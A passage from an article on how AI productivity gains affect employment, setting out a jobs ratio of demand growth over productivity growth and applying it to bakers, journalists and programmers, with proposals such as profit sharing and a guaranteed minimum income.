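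jobs afterwards / jobs before = m / k

Here *k* is the factor by which output per worker rises, and *m* the factor by which sales rise. For the bakers, *k* is 100. If people eat 10 per cent more bread because it is cheaper, *m* is 1.1, and one baker can replace about ninety. If AI lets journalists write three times as many articles and people read 10 per cent more, 37 of every 100 journalists are enough. Only the factor of 100 comes from Ginis; the other numbers are illustrative.

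"Partly" is the right word for journalism. Readers have no use for three versions of the same press release, but they may value an investigation that nobody had time for before, and counting articles doesn't capture that difference. The limit applies to the trade as a whole, but a single newspaper can still win readers from its rivals.

Ginis considers it an open question how AI will affect the number of programming jobs. AI was writing most new code in 2025, according to the indicators he cited, but the world was also producing more code than ever. If programmers become three times as productive and demand for software grows fourfold, there will be a third more jobs.

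That hope depends on people still doing part of the work. Ginis also believes that artificial general intelligence automates a person's whole job rather than single tasks, and if a system does the whole job, *k* has no upper limit and no amount of demand will keep people employed. He expects people to remain responsible for understanding context, coordinating with colleagues and taking responsibility. If those make up a tenth of a job, *k* cannot rise above ten.

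De Roo and colleagues want employers to share the gains through bonuses and employee participation. This would reward experienced programmers who direct the agents, but would not help graduates who were never hired. Ginis called for an urgent debate on a guaranteed minimum income, which would also reach those graduates, though he did not say what it would cost.
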